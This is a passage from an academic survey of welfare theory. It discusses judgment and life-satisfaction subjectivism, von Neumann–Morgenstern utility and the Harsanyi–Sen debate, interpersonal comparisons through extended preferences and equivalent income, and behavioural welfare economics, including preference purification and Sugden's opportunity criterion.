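A defender can answer the charge that Norma's judgment has no content by saying that the theory explains what makes things good for people, not what "good for" means. Coins are money because people treat them as money, and this explanation isn't empty, because treating something as money means accepting it in payment and expecting others to do the same. Similarly, if "good for Norma" has an independent meaning, such as "worth wanting for Norma's sake", she can believe that music is good for her without having any belief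 about her own beliefs.

But a related objection remains. When Norma judges that music is worth wanting for her sake, she usually thinks that something about music, or about herself, makes it so. According to the theory, it is so because she would think so after full consideration. If she accepts the theory and wonders whether to give up the piano, she can try to predict what she would conclude, but she has no further fact about her good to base that conclusion on.

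Attitudes such as Norma's liking for vanilla don't have this difficulty, because they are neither true nor false. It would be strange to say that vanilla is better for her because she believes it is. *The Circularity of Welfare Judgements* (2025) returns to this debate.

### Babies and dogs

Newborn babies have no beliefs about what is good for them, yet their lives can go well or badly. The philosopher Eden Lin uses this as an objection to judgment subjectivism. A defender may say that her theory applies only to adults, and that something else, such as pleasure, determines how well a baby's life goes. Lin then considers a contented baby who grows up and becomes able to believe that things are good for her, but has not yet formed any such belief. If the adult theory now applies, her welfare drops to zero, though she enjoys herself as much as before.

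Dorsey (2017), in *Why should Welfare 'Fit'?*, replies that whatever is good for a being must have a kinship with it, which takes different forms in different beings. For beings who can value things, their valuing creates this kinship. On this view, the growing child has become a different kind of being, with a different relation to her good. This may explain why her judgments begin to matter, but not why her pleasures stop mattering. A theory could count both, but her judgments would then no longer settle what is good for her. Kelley also points out that the reply doesn't help with the case of Felicity, who has the capacity to judge what is good for her and has used it.

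Plant argues in *Life satisfaction and its discontents* that the problem is greater for theories that require a person to assess her life as a whole. He thinks such theories imply that a dog has no welfare, because it cannot assess its life, and so setting fire to it would not make it worse off. Great apes, dolphins and elephants have recognised themselves in mirrors, but giant pandas, sea lions and several species of primate have failed the test. An animal with no sense of itself presumably has no view of how its life is going.

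Asking how a dog would judge its life if it could does not help. Plant replies that a dog with this ability would be a very different creature, and that by the same reasoning Mount Everest would have a welfare, since it too might have opinions if it could judge. He also objects to using one theory for animals and another for humans, because somewhere in our ancestry a child's welfare would then have consisted in something different from her parents', though their minds barely differed. This objection is less persuasive, since a hedonist must also accept that some creature was the first to feel pleasure. The dog is the stronger example because it can suffer even though it cannot judge its life.

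### Satisfaction with one's life

In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), Sumner identifies welfare with authentic happiness. Happiness, for him, includes both feelings and a judgment that one's life is going well overall. It is authentic if it is informed and autonomous. On this theory, a person's judgment about her life stands unless it is uninformed or not autonomous.

The information condition gives other people very little power to overrule her. Suppose a woman is happy with her life and does not know that her husband is unfaithful. If she would be dissatisfied on finding out, her life is not going as well for her as she thinks, but if she would not care, the affair makes no difference to her welfare. A friend who knows about the affair cannot correct her judgment by arguing that deception is bad for everyone, and can only try to predict how she would respond to the news.

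The autonomy condition can disqualify a judgment that the person would never withdraw. If a woman's family has manipulated her into contentment, she may stay contented whatever she learns. Sumner can say that her judgment is not authoritative because it is not truly her own. But she may have no authentic judgment to replace it, and then it is unclear how well off she is.

Bognar (2010) argues in *Authentic Happiness* that Sumner's conditions for authenticity lead him to an extreme form of subjectivism, and also criticises his argument that welfare is subjective. The conditions do allow some extreme verdicts. Rawls's grass counter could know all about the other lives he might have led and, without having been manipulated, still be delighted with his own. Sumner would then have to say that the man's life is going very well for him.

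Plant identifies theories like Sumner's with Parfit's proposal to count only global preferences, arguing that evaluating one's life means comparing it with how one wants it to go. That can't be quite right, because someone who diverts the trolley onto herself may have the life she most wants and still judge that a longer one would have been better for her.

Plant's main objection is that if people are the authorities on how their lives are going, anyone can have a perfect life by deciding that she has one. He says he has decided to judge his own life as going maximally well, as an easy precaution in case the theory is true. Requiring a person to be logical, informed and autonomous does not prevent her from doing the same, because she may choose any reason she likes, such as the fact that two is a prime number.

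Sumner has a good reply to this version of the objection, which is that people cannot usually believe things, or feel satisfied, just by deciding to. But the objection does not depend on a decision. If someone sincerely came to feel that her life was perfect because two is a prime number, Sumner would have to agree with her. Plant thinks it is far more plausible that people judge their lives to be going well because their lives are going well, and that these judgments can therefore be wrong. He adds that, if Sumner's theory were true, governments might do better to encourage people to rate their present lives more highly than to make them richer. Sumner could object to manipulation, but honest advice to look on the bright side need not be manipulative. Kelley notes that Sumner's theory also has trouble with Felicity, because she never judges that her life is going well for her.

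Another objection, which Plant takes from the philosopher Daniel Haybron, is that people can be satisfied with lives they think are going badly, because things could be worse. Plant replies that a theorist can ask how well a person judges her life to be going rather than whether she finds it good enough. This meets the objection to the theory, but the usual survey question asks people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10, so their answers may still reflect what they are willing to put up with.

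Even so, Plant thinks that researchers can have good reasons to use such surveys. The question takes less than 30 seconds to answer, whereas reconstructing in detail how someone felt the previous day takes about 40 minutes. The answers are likely to contain useful evidence about welfare, whichever theory of it is true. Democratic legitimacy or justice may also require respecting people's views about what makes their lives go best, even if ignoring those views would be better for them.

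### Institutions and people's own values

Haybron and Tiberius (2015), in *Well-Being Policy*, develop the argument from respect into an approach they call pragmatic subjectivism. They assume that governments may legitimately try to promote well-being, and ask which conception of it governments should use. They argue that respect for persons forbids a government to assume any theory of well-being, subjectivist or objectivist. It should instead promote what the people it aims to benefit see as good for them, such as pleasure for hedonists and excellence for Aristotelians. They call these convictions "personal welfare values" and distinguish them from mere preferences. An official trying to benefit Bonnie would therefore go by her view that evenings with friends are good for her, even though she prefers to babysit this evening.

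Pragmatic subjectivism does not give anyone constitutive authority. Suppose hedonism is true and officials know it. They can build a swimming pool, which would give an Aristotelian more pleasure, or a library, which she thinks would be better for her because it would help her excel. She is wrong about her good, but as long as only her good is at stake, pragmatic subjectivism still favours the library. Haybron and Tiberius can favour it because a government should not impose its own theory of the good life on her, whereas a judgment subjectivist would favour it because her judgment made it better for her.

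This makes Felicity less of a problem. A government guided by people's own values has none to promote in her case, but it can consistently admit that playing the piano is good for her. It still needs another way to decide how to benefit her, as well as babies and animals.

Respect requires Bob's doctor not to override his values, but it is harder to explain why it would also require a government to promote someone's values. Haybron and Tiberius could answer that concern for people's good gives the government a reason to help them, and that respect limits whose idea of their good it may use. This is persuasive when citizens disagree about the worth of pleasure and excellence, but less so when a person's own values clearly harm her. Suppose the housewife who eats last believes that obeying her husband is good for her as well as right. Respect may forbid officials to make her leave him, but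 it hardly requires them to fund a course that teaches her to obey him better.

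## What does an ordering say about how well off someone is?

Suppose an official treats a woman's own ranking of her possible lives as final about which would be better for her. He may still not know how to help her, because most of what he can offer has an uncertain outcome. If she ranks A above B and B above C, he can't tell from her ranking alone whether it would be better for her to get B for certain or an even chance of A or C.

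Utility numbers don't help him, because in an ordinal theory any numbers in the right order describe her equally well:

| | A | B | C | Average of A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Another set | 100 | 2 | 1 | 50.5 |
| A third set | 3 | 2.9 | 1 | 2 |

By the first set, the gamble is worth the same as B. By the second it is worth far more, and by the third it is worth less. If A is a full recovery, B is life with a manageable illness and C is death, a surgeon who knew only this ranking could not tell whether a risky operation was worthwhile for his patient. The ranking is enough only for easier choices. For example, a 60 per cent chance of recovery is better for her than a 50 per cent chance if the alternative in both cases is death.

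### Preferences among gambles

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get more informative numbers from a person who ranks gambles as well as outcomes. Let death be 0 and full recovery 1. The surgeon asks his patient what chance of recovery would make her indifferent between having the operation and living with the illness. If she answers 80 per cent, life with the illness gets the number 0.8.

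This works for all her gambles at once if her preferences among them meet a few conditions. They must be complete and transitive, and no outcome may be so good or so bad that no change in the probabilities could offset it. They must also satisfy independence: if she prefers one gamble to another, she still prefers it when a coin toss decides whether she gets her chosen gamble or some third thing. There is then a function u such that she prefers gamble p to gamble q exactly when

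Σ p(x)u(x) > Σ q(x)u(x),

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that each gamble gives to outcome x.

If u does this, so does au + b for any positive number a and any number b, and no other function does. The zero and the unit are therefore arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the relative sizes of the gaps are fixed. For this patient, the gap between recovery and illness is always a quarter of the gap between illness and death, which rules out all three sets of numbers in the table. The surgeon could not have worked this out from her ranking alone, since she could have given the same ranking and named any other percentage.

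### Is this a scale of welfare?

In the 1950s Harsanyi used these numbers to defend utilitarianism, the view that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare. He assumed that each person's ranking of gambles meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and so does the ranking of gambles as better or worse overall. He also assumed that one gamble is better overall than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. It follows that the overall value of an outcome is the sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, suitably scaled. This result supports utilitarianism only if those utilities measure welfare.

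Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, objected that Harsanyi had given no reason to think these numbers measure welfare. Suppose another patient is indifferent between B and an even gamble between A and C, so that her numbers could be 10 for A, 5 for B and 0 for C. B might give her half the welfare that A would. Or A, B and C might give her 100, 25 and 0 units of welfare, and she might be cautious, weighing each outcome by the square root of its welfare. The gamble would then offer 50 units on average, but she would settle for a certain 25 to avoid the risk. Both descriptions fit all her preferences, so we cannot tell from her choices among gambles which is right. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, calls it a classic objection that nothing in people's preferences singles out von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers.

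Sen imagined a conversation in which a character like Harsanyi asks what welfare numbers could mean if they are not von Neumann and Morgenstern's. A character like Sen replies that they reflect his own views of welfare levels and the gaps between them, which he reaches by introspection. Harsanyi later replied that if we represent a person's interests by von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers when we choose policies, refusing to call them her welfare is a "cumbersome camouflage operation".

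Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, thinks that Harsanyi failed to grasp the objection but was right not to accept it. She imagines people storing cubic packages who wonder whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. The question has no answer until they decide whether "twice as big" refers to side length, face area or volume. Greaves tentatively concludes that "well-being" was similarly indeterminate, at least before decision theory. People could say which of two lives was better for someone, but their use of the word did not fix a precise scale for how much better. On this view, Harsanyi was free to make the word more precise by tying it to von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale.

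She also gives a reason to prefer his scale to some of its rivals. A hedonist might count the distinct degrees of happiness between two states and treat them as equal steps, but one step might matter much more than another. A scale based on which gambles are better for a person is at least connected to how much each change matters to her good.

Greaves is persuasive about the word "well-being", but her argument starts from facts about which gambles are better for a person, and a preference theorist has to replace these with facts about which gambles the person prefers. *Well-Being Measurement* (Adler and Decancq 2021) reports Adler's defence of this step, which is that if we defer to Philippe's preference between two lives out of respect for his autonomy, we should also defer to his preference between lotteries over such lives. But suppose a car accident makes Philippe more cautious about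 money, while his ranking of lives stays the same. On the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, the gap between a poor life and a comfortable one is now larger relative to the gap between a comfortable life and a rich one. It is hard to believe that the accident changed how much good a comfortable income would do him. Philippe's autonomy supports his right to decide which risks to take, so we have a reason to respect his caution when choosing for him, but it does not settle what that caution shows about his welfare.

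### Norma's numbers and Clara's

Even if this scale does measure each person's welfare, it doesn't show whether one person is better off than another, or which of them would gain more from some change. Each person's numbers have their own arbitrary zero and unit. Adler and Decancq illustrate the problem with two people's preferences over three bundles of goods. Suppose the people are Norma and Clara. Norma's utilities for the bundles are 1, 3 and 5, and Clara's are 1, 5 and 4. We can multiply Norma's numbers by 50, or add 10 to Clara's, without misdescribing either woman's preferences, even among gambles:

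| Bundle | Norma (× 50) | Clara | Norma | Clara (+ 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Second | 150 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Third | 250 | 4 | 5 | 14 |

In the first pair of columns, Norma is better off than Clara whichever bundle they both have, and she gains more from exchanging the first bundle for the second (100 against 4). In the second pair, Clara is better off with every bundle and gains more from the exchange (4 against 2). Harsanyi's theorem has the same gap. Greaves accepts that, even if Harsanyi's scale measures each person's welfare, he has shown only that overall good is a weighted sum of people's welfare, and the weights could favour some people over others.

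In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) argue that some comparisons of well-being between people are plainly true, whereas a follower of Robbins might conclude that all such comparisons are meaningless. In their example, Donald gives five dollars to a charity that supplies mosquito nets, and he loses far less than a child in a malarial region can expect to gain. They add that economists who try to avoid these comparisons by asking whether a policy's winners could compensate its losers in effect assume that a dollar is worth the same to everyone.

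Hedonists can try to explain Donald's case by comparing brain states, and objective list theorists by comparing people's circumstances. Theories that give each person constitutive authority through her preferences face the greatest difficulty, because they start from a separate ranking for each person.

### Preferring to be someone else

Harsanyi's solution was to extend each person's ranking to cover other people's lives. Greaves and Lederman explain it with two diners, Makena, who prefers meat, and Laurence, who prefers fish. Makena might also prefer eating meat as Makena, with Makena's tastes, to eating fish as Laurence, with Laurence's tastes. This is an extended preference. If everyone shared it, a preference theorist could say that Makena with her meat is better off than Laurence with his fish. Extended preferences among gambles would also let the theorist compare the sizes of the two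 diners' gains.

Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, objects to Harsanyi's method of forming these preferences by imagining being another person. Sue Dean, born in 1980, is asked to compare having Cleopatra's life with having Shakespeare's. But she could not have been born in the first century BC or the sixteenth century AD, so she is comparing two impossibilities. Greaves and Lederman think the comparison still makes sense. A madman can believe that he is David Hume without believing that two different men are one man, and someone can similarly prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus.

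Adler's other objection is that Sue may prefer one of these lives for reasons unrelated to how well it goes for the person living it, such as moral reasons. He therefore replaces empathy with sympathy. Sue should ask what she would want out of concern for Cleopatra or Shakespeare, and also draw on her own judgments about well-being. This makes her answer more relevant to their welfare. But Greaves and Lederman point out that if her comparison between two people is a belief about which of them is better off, a preference no longer explains why one is better off.

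People's extended preferences may also differ. Harsanyi thought they would agree if the descriptions of the lives included whatever had caused each person's tastes. Greaves and Lederman answer with an example from Broome, in which Olga values intellectual achievement above money and Neil has the reverse priorities. Olga may know exactly what would have made her love banking and still prefer to be an academic with an academic's tastes, so people can still disagree when they know what caused their tastes.

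This disagreement can make the theory contradict itself. Suppose Olga and Neil are the only two people, and rank four possible lives from best to worst as follows:

- Olga: Neil as an academic, Olga as an academic, Olga as a banker, Neil as a banker.
- Neil: Olga as a banker, Neil as a banker, Neil as an academic, Olga as an academic.

A preference theory should let Olga and Neil each settle which of their own lives is better. So Olga is better off as an academic than as a banker, and the reverse is true of Neil. The theory should also accept any comparison on which they agree, and they agree that Olga the banker is better off than Neil the banker, and that Neil the academic is better off than Olga the academic. Together these comparisons form a cycle in which Olga the academic is better off than Olga the banker, who is better off than Neil the banker, who is better off than Neil the academic,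 who is better off than Olga the academic.

The theorist could avoid the circle by requiring Olga to accept Neil's ranking of his own lives. But Olga may think so little of a banker's tastes that she would want them frustrated if she had them, and ordinary standards of information and consistency don't rule out this preference.

Greaves and Lederman consider two stronger standards of rationality. Under the first, a rational person's preferences cannot conflict with the truth about who is better off. If Olga and Neil are both still rational despite disagreeing, there can be no truth about which of their lives is better. Any disagreement between rational people would rule out such a truth in the same way, so if even one rational person thought education a curse, nobody could be better off than someone else by being better educated. Under the second standard, all rational people must have the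 same extended preferences, which match the truth about welfare. This restores the comparisons but makes the explanation circular, because one life is better than another because rational people prefer it, and people count as rational partly because they prefer the better life.

### Equivalent income

Fleurbaey (2008), in *Willingness-to-pay and the equivalence approach*, defends a method that needs only each person's ranking of her own situations. An economist using this method chooses a reference situation, such as good health. A person's equivalent income is the income that, combined with good health, she would find as good as what she has now. It equals her actual income minus what she would pay to be healthy.

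Suppose Norma earns 30,000 a year and Clara earns 28,000, and they have equally bad asthma. Norma would give up 10,000 a year to be rid of it, and Clara would give up 4,000:

| | Income | Would pay for good health | Equivalent income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norma | 30,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Clara | 28,000 | 4,000 | 24,000 |

By this measure Clara is better off, though Norma has more money and the same health. This violates the principle that anyone with more money and no worse health is better off. Norma considers her situation just as good as being healthy on 20,000, and Clara considers hers just as good as being healthy on 24,000. By that principle, Norma is better off than Clara as things are, but Clara would be better off than Norma if both were in the healthy situations they consider just as good as their own. Fleurbaey concludes that any measure that respects people's indifference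 between their own situations has to limit the principle. Equivalent income keeps it for people in the reference situation, so of two healthy people, the one with more money is better off.

The choice of reference can change who counts as better off. If the reference were asthma instead of good health, each woman's equivalent income would be her actual income, and Norma would count as better off. Fleurbaey admits that neither woman's preferences can settle which reference to use, and argues that the choice should rest on an ethical theory. He suggests choosing a situation in which it seems reasonable to compare people by income alone. Good health qualifies because few people think we need to know how much two healthy people value their health before comparing them. Asthma seems a worse choice because one person may mind it much more than another.

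Sen objected that such measures ignore how strongly people feel. Two people with the same ranking and the same circumstances have the same equivalent income, even if one is ecstatic and the other miserable. Fleurbaey replies that happiness can be one of the aspects of life that people rank. He is more suspicious of comparing people's reported satisfaction. A man whose circumstances have worsened may be less satisfied than one whose circumstances are improving, though both would rather have the first man's life. Fleurbaey addresses moods, but not Heathwood's view that strength of attraction is what matters to welfare.

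Equivalent income also does not reflect attitudes to risk. If two people rank all certain outcomes alike but one is more cautious, they have the same equivalent income whenever their circumstances are the same. Adler and Decancq point out that a measure based on von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, however we scale it, will sometimes assign them different welfare in the same circumstances. Scaling that measure also requires an ethical choice. Adler suggests choosing one very good and one very bad bundle, judging that everyone would be equally well off with the good one, and likewise with the bad one, and scaling everyone's utilities to match.

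Suppose an official can pay for only one asthma treatment and wants to give it to whichever woman is worse off. He treats Norma if he uses good health as the reference for comparing them, and Clara if he uses asthma. Complete authority over the ranking of her own possible lives gives neither woman authority over this choice, because her ranking doesn't cover the other woman's life. If the treatment might fail or do harm, the official also has to find out how each woman ranks gambles. He then has to decide whether her caution affects how much good the treatment would do her, or only which risks he may take on her behalf.

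## What counts when a person's choices contradict one another?

An official who compares Norma with Clara needs to know at least how each woman ranks her own possible situations. But a person may sometimes have no such ranking, because people's choices change with details that seem irrelevant to their interests.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a 1990 experiment in which Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked students to value a coffee mug. Some students chose between a mug and each of a range of sums of money. Others received a mug as a gift and then said whether they would sell it back for each of the same sums. Both groups had the same options, to leave with a mug or with the money, but the median value was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. No student did both tasks, so the experiment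 does not show that any individual's choices contradicted one another. But the experimenters assigned students at random, so the two groups presumably liked mugs about equally, and many sellers would probably have given lower figures as choosers.

What people choose also depends on when they choose. In a 1998 field experiment, Read and van Leeuwen offered workers a free snack for delivery a week later. Some workers chose just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. Whatever the delivery time, those who chose in the late afternoon were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar instead of an apple. Defaults also affect choices. According to Bernheim, contributions to 401(k) plans, a kind of American workplace pension, change substantially when the default rate rises from 0 to 3 per cent, although employees are free to choose another rate.

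Psychologists can explain such effects without deciding which choices are right. Losses attract more attention than equal gains, and hungry people imagine future hunger more vividly than people who have just eaten. These explanations don't show whether $7.12 is too much for a mug or $3.12 is too little.

### Which choices are mistakes?

Bernheim keeps two of the three premises of standard welfare economics and drops the premise that people have stable preferences. He thinks people weigh the different aspects of their experience only when they have to choose, so he allows that their surroundings can affect the weights.

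He keeps the premise that each person is the best judge of her own well-being, but limits it to direct judgments, which are about ends, and to indirect judgments, which are about means, when they are correctly informed. This excludes Norma's choice of the yellow box, which held pears but which she remembered as holding bananas. He also keeps the premise that people aim to benefit themselves when they choose, though this is hard to accept about people like Bonnie, who prefers to babysit because she has promised to.

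Many economists define mistakes circularly. They call a choice a mistake if it conflicts with the person's true preferences, and then infer her true preferences from the choices that are not mistakes. Bernheim's definition avoids this by setting two conditions. The person must have misunderstood her options or their consequences, given the information available to her, and she would have chosen a different option if she had understood. The second condition is necessary because if Norma had liked pears better than apples, she would have chosen the same box even without the misunderstanding.

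Regret alone does not show that a person made a mistake. If Norma opens the yellow box and says she would have been happier with apples, she may simply have changed her mind. If she says she had forgotten about the pears, she has identified a misunderstanding. An American in London makes a more dangerous mistake when he knows that traffic comes from the right but looks left out of habit and steps in front of a bus. Bernheim would pull him back and expects the man would thank him.

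It is harder to show that someone has misunderstood an investment. Asset A is a $10 investment that grows by 6 per cent a day for 15 days, and asset B pays $24 after 15 days. Their payoffs are almost identical, since 10 × 1.06¹⁵ ≈ 23.97. Suppose Norman, a saver, would pay up to $18 for B but only $12 for A. The gap does not by itself show that he has made a mistake, because the two descriptions may draw his attention to different things. But if he also fails a test on compound interest, an analyst has good reason to disregard his valuation of A and rely on his valuation of B. Judged by his valuation of B, Norman could lose almost $6 by refusing to buy A at a little over $12.

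Bernheim and two colleagues used pairs of assets like these to evaluate a course on compound interest. People learned the material, and their valuations changed in a direction that seemed to correct a common error. But they were responding to the course's motivational rhetoric rather than its substance, so they changed their valuations indiscriminately and were no better off overall.

### Unambiguous choice

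Suppose Norma's choices still conflict after an analyst has set aside all her mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose following her choices where they agree and leaving the other comparisons open. Norma unambiguously chooses x over y, written x P* y, if she never chooses y when x is available in any situation that the analyst counts as relevant to her welfare, however the options are presented.

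For example, suppose the least Norma would accept for a mug varies between $3 and $5, depending on how someone puts the question, and the analyst finds no misunderstanding behind any of her answers:

| Money offered | When her price is $3 | When her price is $5 | Better for Norma |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | Keeps the mug | Keeps the mug | The mug |
| $4 | Takes the money | Keeps the mug | Left open |
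| $6 | Takes the money | Takes the money | The money |

The mug is therefore worth between $3 and $5 to her. Bernheim does not settle on the midpoint, because her choices give no reason to pick $4 over any other figure in the range. If the analyst later learned that she had asked for $5 only because she misheard the question, he could disregard that answer and the range would narrow.

This criterion never requires an analyst to overrule a choice he has counted. If Norma took y from a menu that included x, then x is not unambiguously better than y, because that would require her never to take y when x is available. The criterion also cannot produce a cycle. If x were better than y, y better than z, and z better than x, she could not choose anything from a menu of all three, because she would never take any of them when one of the others was available. Bernheim reports a theorem that no other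 criterion has both of these properties and also ranks x above y whenever she never chooses y when x is available.

The criterion's disadvantage is that it may leave many comparisons open, though it left few in the case of pensions. Employees generally act as if changing their contribution rate were very burdensome, and most explanations of this behaviour imply that in other circumstances they would treat the burden as tiny. Still, Bernheim and his co-authors reached similar conclusions about the best default whichever attitude they trusted, because only the employees who change their rate bear the burden, and they tend to be the ones who act as if it were small.

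Norma could deny that her choices conflict. Jack made his cycle of preferences disappear by describing his options more finely, and she could similarly say that a mug she already owns is a different thing from a mug someone offers her. Bernheim and Rangel give a practical answer to this for choices that change over time. Suppose a person picks x over y today but would have picked y over x yesterday. If she picks "x, chosen by me today", an official acting for her cannot provide it. He can provide only "x, chosen by an official", and she has never chosen between that and anything else. So an official who wants guidance from her choices has to treat when and how she made them as circumstances of the choice, not as part of what she chose. This gives him a good reason to do so, but it doesn't prove that the circumstances are unimportant to her.

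They also decline to say whether yesterday's choice or today's is the better guide. People may judge better when temptation is distant, or they may appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is near.

In their 2008 paper, Bernheim and Rangel suggest that choices may deserve respect simply because they are choices. That reason fits a right to decide better than it fits any claim about welfare. In his later work, Bernheim respects choices because they express a person's judgment of her own well-being. On both views, she has the last word where her choices agree, and nobody has it where they conflict. But her choices may agree only because she always chose under the same conditions. Suppose Joe takes whichever food a cafeteria displays most prominently. If every cafeteria he visits puts cream cake at the front, an analyst with no other evidence may conclude that cake is unambiguously better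 for him than fruit.

### The preferences a person would have without errors

A cafeteria director can't leave the comparison between cake and fruit open, because she has to put something at the front of the counter. Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used this example to argue that some paternalism is unavoidable. In *Nudge* (2008) they recommend arranging options to steer people without removing any, with the stated aim of making them better off "as judged by themselves". But customers' choices depend on the display, so the director can't discover their judgment just by watching what they choose. Thaler and Sunstein appeal instead to what customers would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

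Hausman calls this kind of reconstruction "preference purification". Some economists have turned it into a calculation. Suppose a physician must treat an unconscious patient whose earlier answers to a survey about risky treatments contradict one another. Han Bleichrodt and two co-authors propose estimating how much extra weight the patient gives to losses and how she distorts probabilities, removing both effects, and choosing the treatment that ranks highest on the corrected figures.

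Their method assumes that the patient's answers would satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions if she made no errors. But many thoughtful people violate those conditions when they face the following choices, which come from the economist Maurice Allais:

- In the first, they can have $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.
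- In the second, they can have an 11 per cent chance of $500,000 or a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000.

Many people take the certain $500,000 in the first case and the chance of the larger prize in the second. Together, these choices violate independence. In the first case, both options include an 89 per cent chance of $500,000. The second case differs only in that this 89 per cent chance pays nothing. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory of rational choice includes a similar condition, gave the same pair of answers at first. He changed his mind after rewriting the gambles as tickets in a lottery, but he still felt drawn to his original preferences. It is hard to believe that he had held the revised preferences all along. He seems to have formed them to fit a theory he accepted.

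Infante and colleagues argue that economists who purify preferences rely on an implausible picture of people, in which a perfectly rational agent is trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent can form coherent preferences, but the shell gives it poor information, miscalculates, and fails to carry out its decisions. Few economists would say they believe this, but Infante and colleagues charge that they reason as if it were true, without any psychological evidence that the inner agent exists. If Joe takes the cake because it is at the front, the psychology of attention explains his choice, and it would explain equally well why he took the fruit if the fruit were at the front. Saying that one of these choices expresses his true preference adds nothing to the explanation.

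They also ask whether better reasoning would free Joe from the influence of the display. They imagine SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how the cake would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. But what he knows and cares about may not settle whether the enjoyment outweighs the effect on his health. If he then feels inclined towards whatever is at the front of the display, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. Even if a rational person must have a complete ranking, and SuperReasoner therefore has to adopt one, any preference he adopts arbitrarily is not one that Joe already has.

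This is a powerful objection to the idea that everyone has a complete set of hidden preferences. It does not show that people never make mistakes. Infante and colleagues accept that consumers make a mistake when confusing tariffs lead them to pay more than they need to for the same energy. Those tariffs can be ranked objectively by price, and we can safely assume that consumers share that ranking, but there is no such ranking of cake and fruit.

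Hausman agrees that there are no inner rational agents, but denies that purification requires them. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks these facts about the actual Joe are enough to show that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, reply by adding to the story. Joe also thinks that life's small pleasures matter, and that a person can stick too rigidly to his resolutions. He regrets buying the cake when he looks in the mirror, but he would also have regretted arriving at the cafeteria with too little money to buy it. Asking him which setting brings out his true self may not help, because his answer may depend on where he is when asked.

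Hausman's inference would be more convincing if Joe regretted the cake in almost every setting, even the cafeteria, and never regretted the fruit. That would be good evidence that health matters more to him. But many people's regrets are more like the second Joe's.

A later defence of purification relies only on whether a person's attitudes fit together, not on any hidden process. On this account, Joe's purified preferences are those of the coherent person who differs least from him. Suppose he intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit, and knows that the choice is up to him, but intends to choose cake. These attitudes conflict, and Joe would become coherent if he intended to choose fruit instead. An economist can work this out without assuming a rational agent inside Joe, just as an editor can correct an inconsistent manuscript without assuming that a perfect version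 already exists.

However, Joe would also become coherent if he gave up his intention to stay healthy instead of his intention to eat cake. Defenders of this account can choose between the two intentions using outside evidence, such as the common knowledge that health is usually good for people. This is reasonable if preferences are only evidence of welfare, as Hausman holds, but it means that Joe's own attitudes do not settle which intention should count. The example also oversimplifies Joe's attitudes. He probably doesn't believe that his health requires fruit today, since one slice of cake will hardly hurt him. His attitudes may be coherent both in the cafeteria and in front of the mirror, and differ only because he weighs health against pleasure differently in the two places.

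Purification therefore gives Joe authority over the materials from which someone else reconstructs his preferences. Where those materials do not determine what he prefers, that person has to use her own judgment, even if she presents the result as his preference.

### Opportunity instead of welfare

Robert Sugden, one of purification's critics, has proposed that economists rank sets of options instead of ranking outcomes by how well they serve people's interests. *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma, 2020) describes his opportunity criterion, under which a change benefits a person whenever she can still choose everything she could before and something new as well. If a cafeteria that sold only cake starts selling fruit too, Joe gains, whether he would take the fruit every day, occasionally or never.

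The criterion doesn't require Joe to have coherent preferences. Sugden's *Measuring Opportunity* recommends measuring a person's opportunity to satisfy preferences in general, not just the preferences he actually has. This suits Sugden's contractarian approach, on which economists should address their recommendations to citizens rather than to a benevolent planner, and each citizen has to see that a policy is in her interests. His *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* maintains that, on this approach, opportunity takes priority over welfare and over particular ingredients of well-being, such as health. Joe therefore has something close to a right to decide, and economists don't need a view on whether he decides well.

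The criterion applies easily only when one menu contains everything on the other. It does not show whether Joe would be better off in a cafeteria that sells only cake or in one that sells only fruit. Some people also have reasons to want fewer options. Bernheim mentions a dieter who becomes irritated when he has to turn down tempting food and might enjoy his lunch more at a restaurant without desserts. The option of asking the waiter to hide the dessert menu might help him even more, but he may be tempted not to ask.

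Thoma agrees that purification cannot supply everyone with a complete set of preferences. If economists mean that Joe already has such preferences, they must say that he acts against his own better judgment whenever his choices are inconsistent. That is implausible for someone who gives the usual answers to Allais's questions. If they mean that he would have such preferences in better circumstances, those preferences may have little to do with what he wants now.

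But Thoma thinks this is not enough reason to give up ranking outcomes, because economists can appeal to the desires from which people form their preferences, such as Joe's desires for health and pleasure. On this view, an option is better for Joe if it serves those desires better overall. If he chooses the same option in every setting, his desires probably favour it clearly. If his choices vary and he has misunderstood nothing, his desires may be too imprecise to settle which option is better for him, in which case there is no fact for an economist to discover. Thoma concludes that Bernheim and Rangel are right to leave such comparisons open, although Sugden groups them with economists who purify preferences.

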